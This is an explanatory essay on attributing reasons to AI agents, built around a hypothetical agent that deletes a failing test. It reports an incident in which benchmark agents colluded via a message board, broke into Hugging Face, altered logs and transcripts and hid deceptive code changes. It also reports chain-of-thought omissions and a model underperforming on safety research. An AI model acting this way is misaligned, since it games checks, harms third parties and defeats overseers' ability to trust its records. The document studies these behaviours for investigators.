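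Chalmers calls these combinations of an attitude and a proposition propositional attitudes, and he wants to build systems that log them. His toy log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A better log would also link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second, which he calls reason logging. In a log of the deletion, the programmer would look for a link from "the test is outdated" to the goal of removing the test. That link would correspond to Davidson's "because". Nobody can produce such a log today, and Chalmers says the field has no broad and reliable techniques for it.

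On most theories of mental content, whether a state stands for the test's being outdated depends on what the state correlates with (information) or what it makes the system do (use). Chalmers describes work on a network that played the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. That alone showed only a correlation, and correlations are easy to find. But when they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile, which is much better evidence that the activations represented the tile's color. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also lists use, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity, among the conditions that a belief-like representation must meet.

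A model's activations can contain information that the model does not reliably use. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze, picking up a key to open a door. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. Before the model began to reason, simple classifiers could determine from its activations, with 100% accuracy, whether it held the key, even in situations the classifiers had not seen before. But the model's moves reflected such information less reliably than its activations did. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. Editing the activations gave the researchers only limited control over the model's next move, whereas inserting written reasoning from a different decision redirected that move.

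An investigator may therefore be right that the model "knew" the test was outdated and still not have explained the deletion. The representationalist also needs to show that this state caused the deletion.

### The pattern as a whole

Interpretationists look for a system's reasons by asking which beliefs and aims make the best sense of everything it does. They don't think a reason has to be a separate item inside the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. One predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them.

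Dennett thought that if attributing beliefs to a system predicts its behaviour well enough, the beliefs are real. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain his test with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Some groups of cells form a "glider", a shape that travels across the grid. The glider consists only of cells, but anyone who ignores it has to calculate every cell to predict what happens next. The pattern is real because it allows a shorter description than a list of all the cells. In the same way, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions that a lower-level description doesn't.

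Davidson contributed to this tradition with what he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts knowing nothing of a person's beliefs, desires or language and has to work out all three together from behaviour. David Lewis's version, as Chalmers explains, also gives the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. The need to work out beliefs and meanings together matters for the deleted test. An agent that writes "outdated" about every test it deletes, including tests written that morning, may be using the word to mean roughly "in the way" rather than holding false beliefs about the tests' age.

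One worry is that this attributes reasons to too many systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of interpretationism threaten to give beliefs and desires to thermometers. Dennett answers that the attribution counts only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents pass on every viable version of the theory. That seems premature, because passing depends on how consistent the behaviour is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) calls the usefulness of attributing agency good evidence of real agency, but also notes that a model may answer inconsistently when the user or the prompt changes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find robust internal representations in language models but leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

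The maze experiment gives a rough idea of how well such attributions predict behavior. Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each position. After the model had reasoned, these values predicted fewer than half of its moves in a held-out set (45.2%), compared with about 25% for guessing among the four directions. A richer account of the model's preferences might do better.

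Interpretationists also have to say whose reasons they are describing. Keeling and Street distinguish a language model from the characters it plays, such as a helpful coding assistant. They consider two people playing Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard. One can predict much of the game from the queen's intolerance, but the simplest account attributes minds only to the two players, not to their characters. Keeling and Street argue that characters in conversations with language models, by contrast, may have minds of their own. If so, "the assistant thought the test was outdated" could be true of the character, even if the best account of the model across all its characters is that it gets test suites to pass.

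### Causes and nothing more

Sceptics think both camps are looking for reasons that don't exist. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares a language model with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet thinks the same of a model's text. In Keshet's view, a model doesn't choose when it draws a token at random from a list of likely ones, or deliberate when it writes out several lines of reasoning before settling on one, because it never recognises any of them as a reason.

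A sceptic can accept every experimental result in this field and still object to calling a cause a reason. If editing a state labelled "outdated" stops the deletion, we have learned that the deletion depended on that part of the mechanism. The sceptic argues that calling that part a reason adds nothing to the finding and may encourage people to trust or blame the agent as they would a colleague.

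*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that "it only predicts the next token" rules out an explanation in terms of beliefs only if the two explanations compete. We don't usually think that an account of someone's neurons shows that they had no beliefs. Token prediction is also an uninformative explanation because it fits whatever the model does, whereas "it deletes tests that it takes to be outdated" at least lets us predict what the model will do with the next test.

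This is a good answer to the argument from mechanism, but it doesn't meet Keshet's demand that the meaning be there for the system itself, regardless of who interprets it. No experiment on the deleted test could settle whether it is. But Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, and a programmer deciding whether to let the agent edit tests needs much less. Chalmers suggests using "models" and "goals" in a sense weak enough that even a thermostat has them, and postponing the debate about minds.

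### Where the verdicts differ

| Finding about the deleted test | Representationalist | Interpretationist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote that the test was outdated | Weak evidence of an inner state | One piece of behaviour to fit with the rest | Text in the form of a reason |
| Changing an inner state from "outdated" to "current" stops the deletion, but in other jobs the agent ignores outdated tests | Probably its reason in this run | Doubtful, since it fits so little else | A cause |
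| Over hundreds of jobs the agent removes outdated tests, passing or failing, and keeps current ones, but nobody can find an inner state for "outdated" | Unproven | Very probably its reason | A dependable regularity |
| The inner state drives the deletion, and the agent treats outdated tests the same way everywhere | Its reason | Its reason | A cause that we understand well |

The representationalist's standard is more useful for explaining a single run, because an agent may act out of character once. The wider pattern of its behavior matters more when deciding whether to give it another job.

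### When two accounts both fit

Two sets of beliefs and aims can lead to the same conduct. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the test's being outdated, $G$ the value it puts on getting the suite to pass, and $L$ the loss it sees in deleting a test that is still current. If it weighs these up in the simplest way, it deletes the test when

$$G > (1-p)L$$

In an example with $G = 1$, a careful agent that is fairly sure the test is outdated might have $p = 0.9$ and $L = 5$, for an expected loss of 0.5. A careless agent that doubts the test is outdated might have $p = 0.2$ and $L = 0.6$, for an expected loss of 0.48. Both expected losses are below $G$, so both agents delete the test, and both might call it outdated. If they had known the test was current, the careful agent would have kept it, because its loss would be 5, but the careless agent would still have deleted it, because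 its loss would be only 0.6.

The programmer can distinguish the careful agent from the careless one by observing more of their behaviour. If the programmer adds a note that a colleague wrote the test last week, the careful agent should keep the test and the careless one should still delete it. But a careful agent that distrusts notes would delete it too, so the programmer then has to check whether the agent relies on notes in other matters, and so on. Okcu and colleagues face the same problem in their maze, where a bad move can come from a wrong belief about the position, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to use either. They say that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

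If more evidence would show which of two accounts is right, the investigator doesn't know the answer yet. The case is harder if the accounts would remain tied however much the system did. An interpretationist may conclude that there is no further fact about which is right. A representationalist can hope that the system's inner states decide between them. Chalmers notes that theories based only on use often leave such cases undecided, which is one reason to consider information as well as use.

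Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the wording of the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. The question "Did it think the test was outdated?" could then have a clear answer for a particular run but not for the model in general.

### A working criterion

Investigators can get a long way without settling any of this. They can treat a consideration as the system's reason for an act if it meets two conditions:

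- The act changes when the consideration changes and everything else stays the same.
- The system can use the same consideration elsewhere, in other decisions that it bears on.

The criterion is close to what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that a reasons-responsive artificial system must systematically change its behaviour in line with facts and norms, though it needn't always do the best thing. The paper suggests that current language models arguably show some of this already. Keshet also makes responsiveness to reasons part of agency, but he denies that language models have it. A sceptic can still run the test and call whatever passes "the consideration that controlled the act" instead of the system's reason.

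A thermostat meets the first condition, since the heating changes with the temperature, but it can't use the temperature for anything else. The model that deletes files whenever the word "outdated" appears fails the first condition, because it would still delete them if the sentence said they were not outdated.

To apply the criterion, the programmer has to change something that the agent actually read. The agent never opened the file's history, so rewriting the history would prove nothing. Changing a date in the test file might work. Because the output is partly random, the programmer has to compare how often the agent deletes the test across repeated runs of each version. If the agent deletes an old test in 18 runs out of 20 and a new one in 17 out of 20, the test's age made little difference. The programmer could then ask the agent to list the tests that need updating, to see whether it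 can use the test's age when nothing is failing.

The criterion can miss a real reason. If the test being outdated and the test failing were each enough for the agent to delete it, the agent would still delete it when only one consideration was removed. The programmer has to remove each separately and then both together. An agent's failure to use a consideration elsewhere isn't conclusive either. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that models have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" because they receive tokens rather than letters, so this failure is weak evidence about whether they can count. Similarly, an agent might fail to mention outdated tests because of the wording of the request.

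The check can also accept a false reason. Davidson's climber believes that loosening his grip would free him of another man's weight, and the belief unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. He passes because he wouldn't have lost his grip without the belief, and he can use it in other ways. Changing what the consideration recommends helps. Had the climber believed that tightening his grip would free him of the weight, his nerves might still have loosened it. For the agent, the programmer can add a rule that outdated tests go into an archive folder. An agent that acts because the test is outdated should now move the file, while one that is only trying to make the suite pass may still delete it. This will catch many deviant causal chains, but nobody has shown that it catches them all.

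## Collecting the records and checking them

To change a date in the voucher test and run the agent again, the programmer needs the file as it was before the deletion, the text the agent had read by then, and the same model. Any of these may be gone by the time someone thinks of the experiment, so an investigator should copy the records before interpreting them, and then check what is missing.

### What to save first

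It makes sense to start with the records that will disappear soonest, usually the state of the machine, since the agent's next job may overwrite the files. Logs come next, because companies delete them on a schedule. Models can also become unavailable. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

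The investigator needs the full transcript. A summary of the voucher run might read "investigated the failing test, found it outdated and removed it". That would omit that the agent never opened the file's history, which was the best evidence in the case. The log also needs to include each command and its result, since "ran the tests" means little without the list of tests that failed.

Investigators can easily forget to collect the settings an agent ran under. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent had a budget that limited how long it could run. METR found that when an experiment could ruin the volunteer's own task, agents often recruited other agents that had little budget left. Without a record of the budgets, an investigator would see only that some agents took reckless risks and others didn't.

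A record needs the model's exact version as well as its name, because one product name can cover several versions. The exact weights and tokens are worth saving too, so that someone can recompute the activations. The text alone may not be enough to recover the tokens, since different token sequences can spell the same text.

Finally, the system under investigation shouldn't be able to access the logs. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face edited or deleted log files on the machines they were using. This didn't affect the transcripts that METR later read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The agents' shared message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board in any way that matters, but can't rule it out. In October 2026,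 METR urged companies to treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure.

### What compaction loses

Compaction is the step in which software such as Codex swaps the earlier part of a long run for something shorter, such as a summary. If $C(S_k)$ is the shortened version of the sequence $S_k$, the next step is

$$S_{k+1} = C(S_k) \oplus \mathcal{M}(C(S_k))$$

Information that $C$ drops can no longer affect the run unless the model finds it again in a file or other outside record. If two different histories would produce the same summary, nothing the model later writes from memory can show which one it had.

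Suppose the programmer's agent first wrote that the test "might be outdated", the summary changed this to "the test is outdated", and an hour later the agent deleted the test. By then the agent was working from a summary in which its own guess appeared as a fact. An investigator who has only the compacted record will think the agent had established that the test was outdated, while one who has only the original will think it knowingly acted on a guess. Avoiding both mistakes requires the text before compaction, the summary, and the point where one replaced the other. Anyone recomputing activations for the later steps has to start from the summary, because that was the model's input.

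Something similar happened to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their containers (closed-off software environments) sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The messages had survived on the board, so METR could tell that part of the transcript was missing. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

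### The Hugging Face inquiry

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

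The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their six days on site were originally going to be two, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Before starting, they agreed on seven questions with the company:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
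5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw written reasoning, and from a copy of the board containing over 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### Were the records complete?

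At first the investigators had far less material. OpenAI began with about 80 transcripts and soon added about 200 more, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a collection can look complete while leaving out most of what happened. The investigators checked it against the board, a separate record, by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

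OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time METR's software traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, matched six more to an agent in the collection, and failed on one. METR concludes that the agents it had transcripts for were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is reasonable, because if the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 would have at most one untraceable message only about 4% of the time. If it were 97%, this would happen about 19% of the time, so 97% is still quite possible. Many transcripts were missing some activity, so METR estimates that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

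Tracing messages can't reveal an agent that read the board but never posted, or one that communicated elsewhere. METR found other channels, but its scans suggest they carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. When METR hid known times and estimated each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covers actions close to another known time, which are easier to estimate. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and its estimates for these were right to within a few minutes.

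Records from Hugging Face, the victim, provide another check. According to The Decoder, the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents' access on July 13, and METR could see in the transcripts that agents lost access then. The comparison is useful because neither record derives from the other.

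A complete record can also be wrong. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the only alterations METR found were small, obvious tests. The alterations probably do little harm to the evidence about motive, because they affected the record of actions. METR searched specifically for agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning and found no evidence of it.

### What the agents wanted

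Early reports, including The Decoder's, said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer (the software that decides whether an agent has passed) worked.

The order of events is good evidence for this. Within hours of the first message on the main board, on the evening of July 8, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. The attack took off on July 11. Agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal an answer key unless they think those answers won't count, as these agents did. They believed, from the ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI used no such check and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they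 had. The belief can explain the attack even though it was false.

The attack also continued work already under way. METR believes most activity on the board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack went into fooling or tampering with the evaluation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many of these agents had no legitimate solution to find.

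METR then had a model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
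| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures do little to distinguish the rival explanations, because an agent that wanted to understand the scorer would also want records of other runs, which might show how those runs were scored. When the model had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for around 60% and obtaining solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

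The order of the two groups would reverse only if more than 15 of the 60 or so agents in the larger group were mislabeled and belonged in the smaller one, with no errors in the other direction. Even when reading everything isn't feasible, a person could check for this by picking 20 of the 60 at random and reading the passages where they decided to join. If 15 labels were wrong, the chance of picking 20 agents and hitting none of the mislabeled ones would be less than one in a thousand.

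The two sets of labels count as one piece of evidence because the same model produced both from the same transcripts. The order of events is stronger evidence because it comes from the board's messages. However, it shows what the agents knew collectively, and an agent that joined on July 11 may not have known that others could produce the flags. METR also reports that interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer. This is weaker evidence because many agents stopped running early on July 12, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators.

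METR's conclusion about the main motive seems right. Its account of the agents' wish to help one another fits less well with the table, where only 21 of the 100 gave that as a reason for joining. Many agents did share discoveries or take risks for the group, but they may have joined this attack for other reasons.

### Letting a model read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the three investigators couldn't have read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each behaviour of interest, such as attempts to deceive humans, the model went through every transcript in pieces short enough for it to process. It listed the entries that seemed to show the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and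 wrote up the results. The investigators read selected passages themselves. They ran this process on the full collection for twelve behaviours and ended up with well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which they had no time to read.

These counts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The search for altered transcripts missed several cases that METR already knew about, so METR expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

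Sol also tended to describe the agent it was reading about too favourably. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second agent review the case, that agent suggested that Sol's write-up might have made the behaviour sound too bad. Wijk called Sol's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Greenblatt wrote that its output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

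METR used Sol to search the records, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. Both models METR names for this work are OpenAI's. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, because that model might not share any bias Sol had in favor of the attackers.

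The method still has some use despite these errors. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The results are most trustworthy where evidence from outside the model confirms them, as the 20 true times did for the reconstructed timeline.

### The terms of access

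OpenAI's terms kept the investigators from examining whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Of the models involved, METR could run Sol but not the research model that most of the attacking agents ran on, so it couldn't test whether that model would still attack if told that nobody would check the transcripts.

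The investigators' private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of raw written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The report paraphrases other passages and marks where the investigators weren't sure what the words meant. Outsiders therefore often can't check an agent's exact wording when that wording is the evidence for a motive.

The Indian Express complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry, confined it to one week of a two-month episode, and let the researchers in for only a few days. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". It made similar complaints about four outside assessments that OpenAI announced later, including one by METR, because the company can limit what the assessors see and, in some cases, choose which staff they talk to.

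METR had answered some of this in its report. It said that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data on request. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, but METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

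That admission supports the critics' case for independent access. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding on motive, which contradicted the early reports and which METR published with the weaknesses of its own evidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, argues that outside evaluators must be free to explain what they couldn't check. For the Hugging Face attack, such a list would include at least these questions:

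| Open question | Why the records don't settle it | What might |
|---|---|---|
| Would the agents have attacked if they had known that nobody would check their transcripts? | No run tested it | New runs of the main model |
| Would they have done something worse? | The terms excluded it | New runs in other situations |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | The terms excluded it, and the transcripts start after training | Training data and records of training |
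| How did the agents try to pass in the end? | Many runs stopped suddenly, and some transcripts lack their endings | The missing endings, and more time to read them |
| Did agents change the board before OpenAI copied it? | The copy came after they had gained the permissions to do so | An earlier copy, or a log of changes out of their reach |

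## Reading the reasoning the system wrote

METR worked out the Hugging Face agents' goals partly from the reasoning the agents wrote while working. The programmer has one sentence of such reasoning, "the test is outdated". In both cases the evidence is text that a model generated before acting, and researchers have spent several years testing how much such text reveals about what produced the action.

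### Text as a cause and as a report

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It typically writes that it needs the third side, works out that 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30.

These steps probably helped to produce the answer, because once the model has written 13, it computes every later token from a sequence that contains 13. The forgetful person in Levy and colleagues' analogy depends on the whiteboard in much the same way.

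But the board would look the same whether the person calculated the 13 from 169 or remembered this triangle from school and filled in the calculation because people expect one. So written reasoning is a good record of the information available to the model at each step, but a much less reliable record of how the model used it.

Many researchers rely on the written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them. In 217 papers, the central claims depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's actual computation. The share was higher in high-stakes fields, at 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems. Those two groups are small, and a model classified the papers from excerpts, so the shares are rough.

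### Planting a hint

It's hard to tell whether an explanation has left out a cause if nobody knows what the causes were. Experimenters solve this by planting one. A typical hint experiment goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that favours a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
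4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

Because a model's output is partly random, some answers would have switched without the hint, and experimenters have to allow for that.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2023, using a pattern instead of an explicit hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's sample questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their written explanations, and when B was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

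In April 2025, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention the hints.

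Barez and colleagues cite an example from a different study that shows how such a justification can come about. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a statement that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8, and arrived at 4. Researchers who traced the computation inside the model found that it had worked backwards from 4 and produced the 0.8 to fit.

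The mention rates show how little we can infer from a silence. Suppose the programmer finds a comment in the voucher test, "legacy, probably safe to remove", and wonders whether it influenced the agent, whose reasoning doesn't mention it. If the agent mentions such influences a quarter of the time, the probability of silence is 0.75 if the comment influenced it and close to 1 if it didn't. Starting from even odds, the silence lowers the probability that the comment mattered from 50% to

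$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 1} \approx 43\%$$

At DeepSeek R1's rate, the probability that the comment made a difference would fall to 38% if the agent didn't mention it. The programmer would learn far more from a mention. If the agent mentions only 2% of the comments that made no difference (an invented figure), a mention raises the probability from 50% to 93%.

### Hints that work through the text

Counting how often models mention a hint may overstate how unfaithful their explanations are. In a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. They applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had been classed as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. For some models, more than half of these explanations counted as faithful on those measures,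 according to Exame.

The trigonometry problem shows how both verdicts can be reasonable. The hint led the model to write 0.8, and having 0.8 in the text may then have led it to write 4. If so, the written steps helped produce the answer, and a different number there might have changed it. The steps would still mislead a reader, because the model wrote 0.8 to reach a number that the prompt had supplied.

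The correction is important to anyone who wants to know whether the model used its written steps, because a model can use those steps and still not mention a hint. It matters less to someone who wants the model's reason, because an explanation that omits the deciding factor is a bad one however the hint influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues accept the caution about mention tests but think that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They seem right, at least about investigations, where the omitted factor is usually what investigators are looking for.

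### Omissions in newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 both came out in early 2025, so current models may mention hints at different rates. In other kinds of tests, newer models have also left important information out of their reasoning. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models for cheating, the models that cheated often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it.

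OpenAI ran something close to a hint experiment on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed that on safety research Astra added unnecessary preliminaries, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work.

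The tasks were otherwise matched, so the description caused the difference, as the hint does in a hint experiment. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. But the missing explanation doesn't show that Astra was hiding a plan. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse them openly. Its reasoning often contained a brief ethical doubt. A reader who knew about the gap might have noticed those doubts, but OpenAI's monitoring software didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

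### The four requirements at work

Barez and colleagues' four requirements for a faithful explanation help to sort these failures. Each step must be causally relevant, the conclusion must causally depend on the steps, and the explanation must be complete and sound.

A model can get the triangle problem past a reader while breaking different requirements in different ways.

| What happens | Requirements it breaks | How to detect it | What the text is still good for |
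|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model answers 32 and doesn't mention the line | Causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness | Remove the line and ask again | Very little, because it describes a process that didn't decide the answer |
| The model writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 and gets 30 | Causal relevance, completeness, soundness | Read carefully | The answer is right, but the written route to it isn't |
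| The model recalls that 13 goes with 5 and 12, but writes out the calculation | Completeness | Look inside the model | A partial account, which somebody needs to check |

Zaman and Srivastava's finding makes the table's first row less clear-cut. If a hint affects the answer through the written steps, those steps are causally relevant, and the explanation mainly fails on completeness. An investigator can't tell from the text whether the hint worked this way.

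The row with the wrong number is the only one a careful reader can catch without running anything. The written steps don't lead from 16 to a perimeter of 30, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text. Barez and colleagues cite similar cases from university mathematics competitions, in which models made nonsensical leaps and still reached the right solution. Flawless reasoning contains no such clue, so an investigator might reasonably be more suspicious of a tidy explanation than of a clumsy one, particularly if the model had to defend its choice to somebody.

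A text that breaks a requirement can still be useful for some purposes. Even if the agent's remark about the outdated test is incomplete, what it says is true if the agent would have acted differently had the test been up to date.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They tested two models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts from a wide range of subjects. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions that usually take several steps to answer.

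At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

- A classifier that they had trained on the model's activations predicted it.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer on the spot.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

If the classifier is right much earlier than the reader, the model's text still seems undecided when its activations already point to one answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the recall questions, the classifier and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On the graduate questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

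To put a number on this, they compared how fast the two accuracies rose as the reasoning went on:

$$|\Delta_{\text{classifier}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

averaged over the length of the reasoning. A value near 0 means that new text helped the reader about as much as it helped the classifier, which they take as a sign of genuine reasoning.

| Model | Recall questions | Graduate questions |
|---|---|---|
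| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits this account almost perfectly. GPT-OSS fits it less well, because its figure for hard questions is still about half that for easy ones. The forced answers show a similar pattern, with GPT-OSS at 0.334 on easy questions and 0.185 on hard ones. So even on hard questions, a good part of the written reasoning can lag behind what the model has already computed.

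Difficulty also depends on the model. When the researchers gave the recall questions to smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 family, the classifier identified the answer later in the reasoning. With the smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need written reasoning to answer a question that a large model can answer immediately.

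Phrases in which a model goes back on a step, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation appeared almost only in answers during which the classifier's confidence changed a lot. This suggests that the model is not just imitating someone thinking when it writes them. The results were inconsistent on whether the phrase and the change came at the same point. "Wait, that's wrong" is therefore decent evidence that the model was unsure at some stage of that answer, but weaker evidence that it was unsure at the line where the phrase appears.

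"Theater" is perhaps too strong a word. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once the classifier was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions and 30% on graduate questions, with similar accuracy. This shows that the later text was mostly unnecessary for getting the answer, but not that the model was pretending. A student who is fairly sure of an answer would give it if interrupted, but may still check it, and the check turns out to be unnecessary if the answer was right.

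### Hard plans and easy choices

Written reasoning is most informative when the model couldn't have reached the result without it. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has to keep track of passwords, failed attempts and the layout of an unfamiliar network over hundreds of steps, and it has to write much of this down. But deciding to delete a failing test instead of reporting it takes very little reasoning. The transcript of a long run may therefore be a good record of how an agent carried out its plan but a poor one of why it chose that plan, which is usually what people want to know when they ask why it did something.

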